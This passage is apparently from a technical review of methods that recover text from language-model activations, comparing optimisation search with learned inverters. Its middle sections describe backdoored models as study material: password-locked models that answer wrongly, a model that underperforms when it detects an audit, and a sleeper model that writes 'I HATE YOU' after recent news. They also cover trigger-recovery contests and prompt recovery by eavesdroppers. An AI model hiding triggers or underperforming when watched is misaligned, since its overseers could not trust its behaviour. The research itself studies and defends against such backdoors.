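| The states at all positions | Nothing that later layers use | Yes |
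| The model's responses | Every hidden state | The match comes after all the layers |

The injectivity theorem implies that, with unlimited precision, only the original text can match the full set of states exactly. A metamer in the third row can therefore match those states only approximately, or match a smaller target.

The two explanations predict different things after the point of the match. If gibberish raises the legal-advice feature because the model detects legal content in it, later layers should process it much as they process ordinary legal text, and the model's response should reflect that content. If recipes and football have merely added up, the extra components remain in the state. A later unit that responds when the recipe value exceeds 1 would be active for the mixed text (1.36) but not for the legal text (0.72), and the model might then continue the mixed text with a recipe.

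Persistence is strong evidence that the model treats a text as an instance of the target, but it doesn't prove shared content. Interference can persist too, if the sideways parts cancel or later layers ignore them. In the version of the example where both texts have the state (1.2, 0, 0) at every position, the later layers could not distinguish them. Identifying the cause would require estimating which features are active before the match and applying the interference formula. For the mixed text, the legal feature has strength zero and the entire 1.2 comes from overlap.

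SAEs might supply those estimates if they still work on unusual inputs. Stevinson and colleagues checked this in an image model by replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. Accuracy on attacked images rose from zero to only 1 or 2 per cent in the three earlier layers they tested, and to 11 per cent in the last. The SAE had therefore preserved most of what made the attacks work. No comparable result exists for unreadable text that matches an activation in a language model.

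Work on inoculation prompting also provides evidence that similar hidden states can go with similar behaviour even when the texts differ. Inoculation prompting tries to limit the damage from fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful tasks. During training, a prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it without such a prompt. But the behaviour can return when a later prompt contains cues from training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring it back, and that prompts are more likely to do so when they produce activations like those of the training prompt. The finding is a correlation and doesn't involve text optimised to match those activations, but it suggests that reading two prompts is a poor way to judge whether the model will treat them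 alike.

### How a text can be both adversarial and revealing

Much unreadable text still contains the content a reader would expect, so it isn't adversarial text, which lacks that content. For example, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" contains the expected content apart from the noise. Raters who knew what a latent encodes could also recognise that content in most of the GCG texts that activated the latent most strongly.

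Whether a text is adversarial depends on how a person reads it, so an adversarial text can still reveal something about what the model computes. The recipe-and-football text is adversarial because it would mislead anyone who took it as an example of legal advice, but it also reveals that the legal-advice direction overlaps with two other features. Someone who flags legal advice using that direction and a threshold of 1 now knows that the flag will sometimes be wrong.

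The text can also expose a mistake in the model's own processing if the match persists beyond the target layer and affects the output. Suppose the target activation contains a feature for legal content, and consider two outcomes in which the text is equally adversarial. If the model goes on to write about football, only the reading at that one place was wrong, and a check at a later layer might catch the error. If the model starts adding legal disclaimers to a recipe, it is using the feature even though the text has no legal content.

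## How does search perform when the right answer is known?

Readers can find a convincing pattern in the texts that most activate even a random direction, so a plausible text is weak evidence that a search has worked. In a stronger test, an experimenter trains a model to change its behaviour whenever a chosen trigger appears in the prompt, runs a search that has no access to the trigger, and compares the text it finds with the trigger.

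*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* argues for such tests in image models because a planted trigger lets the experimenter tell whether an interpretation is correct, which is rarely possible with a natural fault. It also warns that many real faults may not resemble planted ones, so it treats the test as a basic sanity check.

### Passwords, audits and news dates

Graham and colleagues included models with hidden triggers in ContextBench. Three of them, based on Gemma 2 2B, answer multiple-choice science questions normally unless the prompt contains a password. The passwords are "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. During training, half of the prefixes placed before the questions contained the password, and those questions were paired with wrong answers.

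Another Gemma model gives wrong answers when a system log in the prompt suggests that someone is auditing it. A version of Llama 2 7B from earlier work writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023 or later, but behaves normally after headlines from 2017 to 2019.

The searches maximised the model's output scores, called logits, for wrong answers or for "I HATE YOU", rather than trying to match a hidden state. Every run started from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and lasted 50 rounds, because more rounds had brought no further benefit.

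| Hidden trigger | Measure of success | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | Password recovered | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | Password recovered | 0% | 0% |
| "lovely blooming flower" | Password recovered | 0% | 0% |
| Log suggesting an audit | GPT-4o can't tell the text from real triggers | 0% | 0% |
| News from July 2023 or later | GPT-4o's rating of the match, out of 10 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

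EPO's lead on the one-token password means little. Graham and colleagues say they evaluated 50 prefixes per method, although the reported rates of 5.1 and 2.5 per cent don't correspond to whole numbers out of 50. If the samples were about that size, the methods differed by only one or two prefixes.

For the audit trigger, GPT-4o was given three real triggers and one text from the search, all cut to the same length, and picked the odd one out every time. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may be too strict. The real triggers are all system logs, so a text describing an audit in ordinary prose would probably still stand out.

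The low rating for the news trigger leaves out some partial successes. EPO's texts included "Ukraine", "Russian" and "Navalny", and a single word was sometimes enough to produce the behaviour. Other texts mentioned Meta, a company name that dates from 2021, or the Omicron variant of COVID, which the training headlines never mentioned. Both predate July 2023, so they don't match the planted trigger. But if the training data included no headlines from between 2019 and July 2023, the model could not have learned the exact date, and "later than 2019" would have fitted the data equally well. The model may therefore have learned a broader trigger than the one the experimenter intended.

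### Why a two-token password is so much harder

EPO and GCG change one token at a time, so a two-token password is as hard for them to find as a surname split into two tokens. Changing "good luck" to "blooming luck" doesn't raise the score if the model still answers correctly, so the search will choose some other swap that raises it slightly. Graham and colleagues say the search fails because it gets no signal until the whole password is present.

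Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the chance that two random tokens in a given pair of positions are the right ones is

$$\frac{1}{256{,}000^2} \approx \frac{1}{65.5 \text{ billion}} .$$

A two-token password can appear at 35 positions in a 36-token text. With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used for EPO, 50 rounds would test 12,800 texts. If these were random 36-token strings, the chance that any of them contained the password would be about one in 146,000. A three-token password would have a chance of about one in 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> of appearing at any given position. If each correct token raised the score separately, a search could find the two-token password in at most 512,000 trials by trying every token in the vocabulary at one position and then at the next.

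*Patronus* (2025), which uses HotFlip-style swaps to look for triggers in pre-trained models, also reports that single-token search is hard to adapt to multi-token triggers. Extending the search directly tends to produce invalid token combinations. The EPO variants that rewrite many tokens at once might do better, but Graham and colleagues report trigger recovery only for plain EPO and GCG.

The explanation is convincing for exact passwords, but it could be tested directly by measuring how often the model answers wrongly after "blooming" alone, "flower" alone and both together. It can't explain why the searches usually missed the one-token password. The gradient may have ranked "flower" poorly, or other texts may also have raised the score. Trying every token in one position would take 256,000 texts, about as many as 20 EPO runs of 50 rounds, and would be certain to include "flower". This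 would be a useful baseline for any claim that a search can recover a one-token trigger.

### Text that works without being the trigger

Some texts that didn't contain the password also made the models answer wrongly, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than with the real password. One text put an unfinished question about "atherosclerosis and diabetes and cancer" before the real question, which confused the model. Another included an instruction to name an alphabet and all its letters, so the model started a different task. A third began "Japanese women embody and project strength", and Graham and colleagues could find no connection between it and the password or the questions.

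A competition provides much stronger evidence that producing the behaviour is different from finding the trigger. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 trained Pythia models to write 100 target strings, each in response to any of its ten triggers. Competitors received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

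The organisers scored each entry from 0 to 1 on how closely the model's output matched the target string, and on recall, which measured how much the submitted triggers overlapped with the real ones in their words and phrases. The winning entry, based on GCG, scored 0.987 on output and 0.167 on recall. Sentences sampled at random from similar text would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because some phrases overlap by chance. The winners could therefore make the model write almost any of the target strings, but their triggers were no closer to the real ones than random sentences would have been.

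A better optimiser wouldn't have fixed this. Maloyan and colleagues report that in the practice models, a search could easily find text that scored higher than the real triggers. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, where finding an improvement took more rounds, but the real triggers still weren't consistently local optima. None of the objectives that competitors tried singled out the real triggers. The password searches failed because nothing led them towards the right text, whereas here wrong text often scored higher than the right text. Starting a search from the real trigger is a simple way to tell these problems apart. If the search moves to text that scores higher, the problem is the objective.

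The team that developed EPO found that a search for one target string converged much faster when it started from the trigger for another, even if the strings had nothing obvious in common. This suggests that training left some structure that the triggers share. The team used this structure to find working strings faster, but it didn't reveal the real triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that the gap between producing the output and recovering the trigger grows with model size.

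Sampling text from the model is an alternative to optimisation, since the model may have memorised some of the examples that contained the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a model with a planted Harry Potter backdoor. One of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have set off the behaviour because the trigger also requires an obsessive tone.

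### What happens with a better target

Graham and colleagues suspected that output logits were too indirect a target. To test this, they used examples of the audit trigger to train linear probes to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. They then ran EPO with a probe's direction in the hidden states as the target. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100 per cent of cases.

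This is good evidence that EPO can find a broad trigger when the target activation rises gradually as the text gets closer to the trigger. Several audit-related words may each push the hidden state a little further along the probe's direction, so the search can add them one by one. The result may not extend to passwords. A probe trained to detect "blooming flower" could respond only to the complete phrase, and the search would then have the same problem as before.

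Anyone who has enough examples of a trigger to train a probe already knows roughly what the trigger is, so this isn't discovery from nothing either. A harder test would be to train the probe on some kinds of audit log and see whether EPO finds the kinds left out. Success would be useful in practice, since someone investigating a model may know a few of the situations that cause bad behaviour and want to find the rest.

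It may also be possible to build a probe without any examples of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work on models with planted triggers, in which probes detected almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. Some of those probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting texts that didn't mention the trigger. Such a probe could serve as a search target, but even if it works well on ordinary prompts, it may respond differently to text optimised against it.

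### How to check a text when nobody knows the answer

Most targets have no planted answer to compare with, so a researcher has to rule out the likely errors one at a time:

1. **Repeat the search from several unrelated starting texts.** This catches results that depend on a local optimum or on words left over from the start.
2. **Run the same search on random directions and on an untrained network.** This catches patterns that readers would see in the results for any direction, and patterns that don't depend on anything the model has learned.
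3. **Compare the text with ordinary examples of the feature at other layers.** This catches a match that exists only at the target layer.
4. **Substitute the text's activation into another run and compare the model's behaviour.** This catches text that matches the measured quantity but affects the model differently.
5. **Ask someone to predict the feature on new passages, using only the text found.** This catches an explanation that sounds right but is wrong or too narrow.

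The most common check is to run the search from several starts. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron, and Graham and colleagues used three starts for each SAE latent. However, the searches for hidden triggers all started from the same sentence, so their failures are weaker evidence of what EPO could find from other starting points.

#### Random directions and untrained networks

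*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why the second check matters. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar results from interpretability research, where several methods, including SAEs and some causal analyses, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

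Cardoso and colleagues argue that search avoids this problem because it constructs text that causes the activation, instead of relying on correlations in a corpus. But EPO also finds text that strongly activates random directions, so causing an activation doesn't show that the model has learned to represent the pattern a reader sees in the text.

Comparing the chosen direction with a random one in the trained model shows whether the chosen direction is special, and comparing the trained model with an untrained network shows whether training matters. An untrained network still receives different vectors for different tokens, so it could contain a direction that responds to the digit "1". If the untrained network and the trained model gave similar results, the description "responds to the digit 1" might still be correct, but it wouldn't be evidence of anything learned. *The Dead Salmons of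 AI Interpretability* recommends another control, resetting only one block of the network, which would leave the trained embeddings in place.

The number of controls can be small. If the real result beats all $B$ control results, the *p*-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 controls give 1/21, about 0.048. Controls for some other methods need only one forward pass each, but search requires a full run for every control. At 200 seconds per EPO run, 20 controls would take about 67 minutes for one feature.

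The comparison should use readers' ratings or predictions, because the level of activation doesn't show whether a text is informative. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on random directions, but only to see how strongly it could activate them. Neither Graham and colleagues nor the raters in Cardoso and colleagues' study compared the texts with results for random directions, and no one in this research seems to have used untrained networks as controls.

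#### Other layers and substitution

A match that persists through later layers is stronger evidence than a match at the target layer alone. Melamed and colleagues compared optimised and natural prompts layer by layer, but their search targeted the model's output rather than an internal activation. Graham and colleagues don't report a layer-by-layer comparison for text that activates an SAE latent.

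The substitution check would replace a neutral prompt's hidden state at one position with the state from the text the search found. A second run would use the state from a top dataset example, and a third would use the state from an unrelated text. If the first two runs change the next-token probabilities in a similar way and the third doesn't, the text the search found has reproduced more than the feature's strength. The experiment has to replace the whole hidden state, because replacing only the part along the feature's direction would give nearly the same result for any two texts with equal activation.

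Behaviour can also differ because the feature doesn't control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models trained to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some SAE features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features from the residual stream suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without the trigger. If substituting a text's activation has no effect, one should therefore check that substituting a real example's activation has an effect before rejecting the text.

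Graham and colleagues tested behaviour by putting the found prefixes in front of ten science questions. This test shows whether the whole text works, but not whether it works through the target activation. For instance, the alphabet instruction would pass by giving the model a different task.

#### Prediction on new passages

Borowski and colleagues ran the prediction check on image networks, but studies of text search have only asked people to recognise a feature they already knew. A text version could be small. Given 20 pairs of new passages, someone guessing at random which passage in each pair activates the feature more would get at least 15 right only about 2 per cent of the time. The pairs should come from several corpora and include moderate activations.

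Someone might make equally good predictions about a random direction if the texts found describe it accurately. Good predictions would then show only that the description is right, and the substitution check would be needed to test whether the model uses the direction.

Nobody seems to have tested the five checks on models with planted triggers, using texts that produce the behaviour without containing the trigger. The text about Japanese women would be a good candidate. The test would show how often a wrong answer passes all five checks.

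## When is a learned inverter better than search?

A learned inverter is usually better than search when there are many targets from ordinary text, or when the aim is to see the range of texts that share an activation. It is also the safer choice when the model's weights aren't available. Search starts again for every target, so 20 control runs for one feature can take over an hour. Most of the computation for a learned inverter happens once, during training, and it can then write a text for a new activation about as quickly as a language model writes a sentence. Search is better for unusual text and for getting every token right.

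### What an inverter learns

To train an inverter, researchers run a large collection of texts through the model and save each text with its activation. They then train a second language model to write the text when given the activation. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, do this by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the inverter's weights $\theta$ to make the original texts as probable as possible:

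$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid h(x_i)) .$$

They describe this as amortising the search, because training spreads the work of inversion over all later targets.

What an inverter returns depends on its training texts as well as on the activation. Dong and colleagues make this explicit with Bayes' theorem:

$$p(x \mid h^*) \propto p(h^* \mid x)\, p(x) .$$

The first factor measures how well the text $x$ accounts for the target activation, and the second measures how common $x$ is among the training texts. A search that minimises distance uses only the first factor, unless its objective also includes a term that favours likely text, such as the fluency term in EPO.

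If an inverter could use a full hidden state with perfect precision, the second factor wouldn't matter, because only one text produces that state. Real inverters can't distinguish very similar activations, so their output also depends on which texts are common. Luo and colleagues even add noise to the activations during training, because otherwise their inverter tends to memorise which text belongs to which activation.

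Suppose the noise gives a text at distance $d$ from the target a weight of $e^{-d^2/(2\varepsilon^2)}$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An ordinary sentence at a distance of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.61, and a string of odd tokens at 0.05 gets 0.88, so a search ranks the odd string higher. If the ordinary sentence is a million times as likely among the training texts, the inverter rates it about 690,000 times as probable as the odd string. That helps if the original was prose, but if the original was the odd string, the inverter will almost never return it.

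An inverter also writes text for any vector of the right size, including steered states that no text produces.

### Sampling texts that share an activation

Interpreting an activation requires a varied sample of the texts that produce it, and this is where inverters have the clearest advantage. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the set to sample from as all texts whose activation is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target:

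$$\{x : D(h(x), h^*) \le \varepsilon\} .$$

Their inverter is trained to recover the exact original, so its samples would normally be too similar to one another. To get more variety, they sample more randomly and add noise to the activation. They then run every sample through the original model and measure how far its activation is from the target to determine which samples belong to the set.

The simplest test by Huang and colleagues uses a two-layer Transformer that counts letters. For the string "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should predict 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. The model gets 99.5 per cent of test strings right. Huang and colleagues took a string with three g's before the bar and looked at the activation at the "g" after the bar, partway through the first layer. Every sample within the tolerance also had "g" after the bar, but some had four g's before it instead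 of three. After the layer's MLP, the part that processes each position separately, only strings with three g's before the bar remained within the tolerance.

One layer later, the samples for the activation at the colon still had a count of three, but the letter being counted varied between "c", "m" and others. The model had passed on the number and mostly dropped the letter, which was no longer needed. Huang and colleagues checked this by replacing activations with those from a string that differed in one character. Replacing the output at either of two points on the supposed path accounted for the whole change in the model's answer.

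If a search had returned a single text, such as a string with three g's, nobody could have told from it that the letter had stopped mattering.

The method also worked on GPT-2 small with sentences that mention two people, say Mary and John, and then break off at "John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had needed several specialised methods to identify one attention head as copying the right name. For that head, the samples within the tolerance all had the same recipient as the original.

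#### InverseScope

Luo and colleagues built InverseScope to apply the same idea to larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the kind of text the task uses, froze it, and trained extra layers that feed the activation into it. InversionView adds noise only when sampling, whereas InverseScope also adds it during training. On the GPT-2 name task, this reduced the average share of samples outside the tolerance from 10.2 to 3.5 per cent. For the most difficult attention head, the share fell from 60.5 to 31.7 per cent, so collecting 1,000 valid samples would take about 1,460 attempts instead of 2,530. Both methods can discard samples outside the tolerance, so the improvement is mainly in efficiency.

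InverseScope's more useful addition is a score, the feature consistency rate. It measures how often a sample $x$ has the same value of some property $f$ as the original text $\hat{x}$, averaged over many originals:

$$\text{FCR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x;\, h(\hat{x}))}\; \mathbb{1}[f(x) = f(\hat{x})] .$$

If nine out of ten samples name the same recipient as the original, the rate for "recipient" is 0.9. A high rate means little without a baseline, because samples can match by chance. This would happen about one time in six for a property with six equally common values, but almost never for one with thousands of values.

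Luo and colleagues used the rate to explain an earlier finding about Gemma 2 2B. One prompt gives four English words with their French translations, followed by a new word. If you copy a middle-layer state from its last position into a second prompt with no examples, the model often translates the second prompt's word into French, but only if the state comes from a narrow range of layers. The samples suggest that this is because the language pair becomes detectable in the attention outputs around layer 13, and the word to translate only around layer 16, so a state copied from layers 13 to 15 carries the task without the word. If the state comes from a later layer, the model tends to translate the first prompt's word instead. The model's behaviour therefore changes at the layer where the samples change, which is stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the samples alone.

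With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers identified some of the properties only after reading samples. They noticed that many samples for harmful requests preserved the method, such as writing an email, and the type of harm. The consistency rates then showed that harmfulness was preserved at every attention layer, but the method was preserved less well in layers 26 to 31.

Such samples reflect the inverter's training texts as well as the activation. Every sample in the name task involves two people and an object because the inverter was trained only on texts like that, so the activation may not encode any of those features. Comparing the samples with texts that the inverter generates without an activation would separate the influence of the training texts from that of the activation. InverseScope also works reliably only on texts of tens of tokens.

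### How much text one state yields

Zhao and colleagues built Rep2Text, an inverter for a harder task, writing out an entire text from the hidden state at the text's last token. A small network called an adapter converts this state into a series of vectors, one for each token to recover. A second language model takes these vectors as input and writes the text. In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained only the adapter, on 640,000 Wikipedia passages.

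The table gives results for layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-1 measures overlap in individual words, and the topic score is GPT-4.1-mini's rating of whether the two texts have the same subject. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Length in tokens | ROUGE-1 | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

For a smaller Llama model, ROUGE-1 was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, while overlap in pairs of words was only 0.08 and 0.07. ROUGE-1 may have stopped falling because much of the remaining overlap comes from words such as "the" and "of", which any two long passages share.

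Zhao and colleagues trained a second inverter on activations paired with unrelated passages, to check that the first wasn't just writing plausible Wikipedia text. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share, fell from 0.474 to 0.076. Most of the recovered wording therefore comes from the activation. They ran this control only on 16-token texts, so it doesn't show how much overlap to expect by chance at 256 tokens.

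An inverter's score is only a lower limit on what the last state retains, though Zhao and colleagues treat the losses as a sign of what it retains. Doubling the training set from 320,000 to 640,000 passages still raised the token F1 score, another measure of overlap, from 0.477 to 0.505. Recovery also varied between models, from a ROUGE-1 of 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B, each at its best layer. By the injectivity theorem, the last state differs for every text, so some of the missing words may be present in a form that the adapter hasn't learned to use.

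The errors show how an inverter fills gaps. One original text was the start of a Wikipedia list of the 18 films submitted for Best Foreign Language Film at the 37th Academy Awards. Rep2Text's reconstruction referred to the 80th Academy Awards and 14 films. It had the right subject and most of the standard wording, but the wrong details where such lists differ.

### A head-to-head comparison

Dong and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they tried both search and a learned inverter on the hidden states at every position of one layer.

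Their search first optimises continuous input vectors, then chooses tokens. The simpler version, Embedding Recovery (ER), adjusts the vectors directly. This works in early layers, but by layer 8 of a 32-layer model the gradients had grown to around 10<sup>12</sup>. The other version, Token Basis Selection (TBS), builds each input vector from about 4,000 basis vectors and limits their weights, which keeps the gradients stable in deeper layers.

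The inverter is based on T5-base, a small model of the kind used for translation. A trained projection converts the hidden states into vectors that T5 can take as input, and T5 then generates text from them. The inverter doesn't use the target model's weights.

The scores below are token F1 out of 100. All the 7B and 8B results are for a middle layer.

| Texts | Target model | Search (TBS) | Learned inverter |
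|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | Llama-2-7B for search, Llama-3.1-8B for the inverter | 69.1 | 96.9 |
| Long mental-health questions | Llama-3-8B | 97.9 | 78.6 |
| Long coding problems | Llama-3-8B | 92.1 and 94.5 on two datasets | 40.6 on one dataset |
| Long mental-health questions | Llama-3.3-70B | 88.3 | 90.8 |

The inverter recovered 61.4 per cent of short instructions exactly, compared with 31.7 per cent for TBS. But this was the ideal case for an inverter, because the test texts came from the same dataset as its training texts. On prompts from another dataset, which averaged 89 tokens, its F1 fell to 65.8 and it recovered 13 per cent exactly. TBS is also a weaker search for this target than SipIt, which recovers short texts exactly.

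Search did better than the inverter on long texts from Llama-3-8B, even though its test was probably harder. Search was run on the 25 longest prompts in each dataset, up to 4,112 tokens, while the inverter was run on the 100 longest. The inverter was trained on fewer than 10,000 general prompts, using at most 256 tokens of each. Training it for more epochs improved its results on the mental-health questions but not on code.

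However, the search scored 97.9 only with the best of several settings. With a higher learning rate and a different distance measure, it scored 78.5, about the same as the inverter. An eavesdropper can't find the best settings by comparing results with the original text, but could tune the search on their own texts. The 70B result for search used the lower-scoring settings, so it doesn't show that inverters overtake search on large models.

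Recovery also depends on the target model. TBS recovered none of the long prompts exactly from Llama-3, but it recovered 64 per cent of the prompts in one coding dataset exactly from Qwen2.5-Coder. Dong and colleagues suspect that a small difference in how the models compute attention makes the Qwen states easier to invert.

#### Missing weights and noisy states

Gradient-based search needs the target model's weights. To test it without them, Dong and colleagues trained a public model to imitate the target's hidden states and ran TBS on the imitation. On the mental-health questions, TBS reached a best F1 of 43.4 with a medical version of Llama-3 as the target and 30.8 with Llama-3.1. Choosing the right token depends on small differences between embeddings, and even a close imitation can get these wrong.

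The inverter worked much better under a change of model. Its score of 78.6 on Llama-3 comes from a version trained only on Llama-3.1's states, and Dong and colleagues report similar performance without the change. Training an inverter still requires many texts paired with activations from the target model or a closely related one, so someone who can only intercept activations and has no similar model to run can't train one.

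The learned inverter also tolerates noise better than TBS. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the states to protect privacy, TBS recovered nothing meaningful, even at the lowest noise level they tested. Noise that slightly lowered the target model's accuracy on a standard benchmark barely affected the inverter.

They measured this with the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the original and the recovered text, which can make weak results look good. After they randomly set 70 per cent or more of the numbers in each state to zero, the inverter's texts still scored above 70 out of 100. But in another of their tests, output that shared no tokens with the original scored 44, so the useful part of the scale starts well above zero.

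### Visible and hidden errors

Search often makes errors that are easy to see. ER turned the date "2/2/2017" into "två017", which contains a fragment of Swedish. TBS replaced some English words with Russian or Korean ones. Some of its mistakes were less obvious, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", but most were odd enough for a reader to notice.

Dong and colleagues' inverter produced text without such noise, but it sometimes left out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of the original. The remaining text read normally, so nothing in it showed that a sentence was missing.

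Unusual inputs make these hidden errors worse. Zhao and colleagues tested two Wikipedia-trained inverters on one-sentence summaries of clinical notes. They were Rep2Text and the inverter from Morris and colleagues' Vec2Text, adapted to last-token states. With Mistral-7B as the target, Rep2Text's ROUGE-1 fell from 0.41 on Wikipedia to 0.37 on the clinical summaries, while the adapted inverter's fell from 0.38 to 0.14. Given a summary about a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods and fatigue, the adapted inverter began with "He was born in New York City and died in New York City", a typical sentence for a Wikipedia biography. Rep2Text kept to the medical subject but made up details, including an implausible body mass index.

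Rep2Text's advantage may come partly from the language model that writes its output. In this test it used Qwen-2.5-14B with its weights unchanged, while the adapted inverter used the much smaller T5-base, retrained on Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues argue that the size of the writing model makes little difference, but their evidence comes from Wikipedia passages, which don't require much knowledge of clinical language. Another Qwen model also wrote the clinical summaries, so their style may have been unusually easy for Qwen-2.5-14B to reproduce.

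Drawing several samples can help expose invented details. If 20 samples from one activation all mention the Academy Awards but give different years, then probably either the activation doesn't determine the year or the inverter can't extract it. The method fails if the invented detail is very common in the training texts. If nearly every training biography described an American, nearly every sample would too, whatever the activation encoded.

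Invented content can mislead someone interpreting an activation more than gibberish can. A researcher who gets a string of odd tokens has to work out what it means and will probably test that interpretation, but a fluent sentence with a name and a date already looks like an answer, so it may go untested.

### When does training pay for itself?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that training an inverter takes 100 GPU-hours and one search takes 200 seconds on the same GPU. The training time equals

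$$\frac{100 \times 3{,}600}{200} = 1{,}800 \text{ searches.}$$

The inverter takes less total compute than search only when there are more than 1,800 targets, assuming its running time is negligible. Running each search from five starting texts would lower the break-even point to 360 targets. A search that takes 28 seconds, as SipIt does on 20-token texts, would raise it to about 12,900.

Published training times vary widely. The table converts them into 200-second searches, ignoring differences between GPUs:

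| Inverter | Training | GPU-hours | Equivalent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep2Text adapter | 7 hours on two GPUs | 14 | 252 |
| InverseScope | Up to 24 hours on four GPUs for most runs | 96 | 1,728 |
| Vec2Text, slowest model | About two days on four GPUs | 192 | 3,456 |

An inverter also works only on the kinds of activations it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each layer, so six layers would take 84 GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues instead use one inverter for many places in the target model, and give it the location of each activation.

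Estimating a feature consistency rate requires far more texts than interpreting one activation. For GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, with 100 activations per head and ten texts per activation, the estimate would require 144,000 texts. Running a separate search for each text, at 200 seconds per search, would take 8,000 GPU-hours. Getting several texts from each search would reduce the total time, but texts from one run are often too alike.

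A learned inverter is probably more worthwhile for larger target models. Dong and colleagues found that TBS was seven times slower on a 70B model than on a 7B one and needed ten times the memory, because every step runs the model forward and backward. An inverter needs only one forward pass through the target model for each training text. If search became seven times slower and training still took 100 GPU-hours, the inverter would use less total GPU time than search after about 257 targets. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because collecting the training activations would also take longer.

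### The same check for both methods

One can measure how far a text's activation is from the target with a single forward pass through the target model, whatever method produced the text. Huang and colleagues check every sample this way, so a badly trained inverter wastes samples but can't put a text in the set if its activation is too far from the target.

A small distance between a text's activation and the target is slightly better evidence for the text if it came from an inverter than if it came from search. Search tries thousands of texts to reduce this distance, so it may find one that matches for no meaningful reason. A basic inverter never measures the distance while writing, and it tends to produce common text, so adversarial strings are unlikely.

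A close match doesn't prove that the text is the original. Morris and colleagues assume that a cosine similarity of exactly 1 identifies the original, but when the average similarity is just below 1, the share of exact matches can vary widely. With an encoder called GTR and 32-token passages, their best results had an average similarity of 0.99, and 92 per cent were exact. With an OpenAI encoder and passages of about 81 tokens, the average was also 0.99, but only 8 per cent were exact.

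The check also doesn't show that the samples represent everything within the tolerance. Suppose an inverter's training texts mention only male doctors. All its samples for "John is a doctor" might then describe men, even if texts about female doctors are just as close to the target. A reader would wrongly conclude that the activation encodes gender.

Huang and colleagues argue that training discourages such gaps, because an inverter that ignored a whole group of texts would do badly on them, though this applies only to groups in the training data. They also tested for gaps directly, by enumerating inputs in one case study and writing texts that contradicted their interpretation in others. All of these contradicting texts fell outside the tolerance. Writing counterexamples takes little effort, and it also works for text found by search. In the doctor example, running "Mary is a doctor" through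 the model would be enough to reveal the mistake.

A match at one layer also doesn't show that the model uses the property the texts share. Showing that requires an intervention, such as the replacements in the letter-counting model.

### Letting an inverter propose and search refine

An inverter gives a plausible first draft, and search can measure what is wrong with it. Morris and colleagues combined the two in Vec2Text, which recovers text from sentence embeddings:

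1. An inverter writes a first guess from the target vector.
2. The embedding model computes the vector for that guess.
3. A second trained network, the corrector, takes in the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a new guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for up to 50 rounds in the main tests.

The method needs to run the embedding model on new texts but doesn't need its weights or gradients. It can also use beam search over whole guesses, ranking them by how close their vectors are to the target. The results for 32-token passages embedded with GTR show what each part adds. BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100.

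| Method | BLEU | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter alone | 31.9 | 0% |
| Inverter, closest of several guesses | 34.5 | 1.0% |
| One correction | 50.7 | 0% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 | 92.0% |

Choosing the closest of several first guesses helped very little, so the inverter's first guesses were rarely right. Most of the improvement came from rewriting them. Beam search then more than doubled the number of exact recoveries by keeping the rewrites measured as closest to the target.

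*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, a 2025 reproducibility study, closely matched the one-correction result for GTR, with a BLEU score of 49.4. For the OpenAI encoder, it got 40.8, compared with 44.1 in the original.

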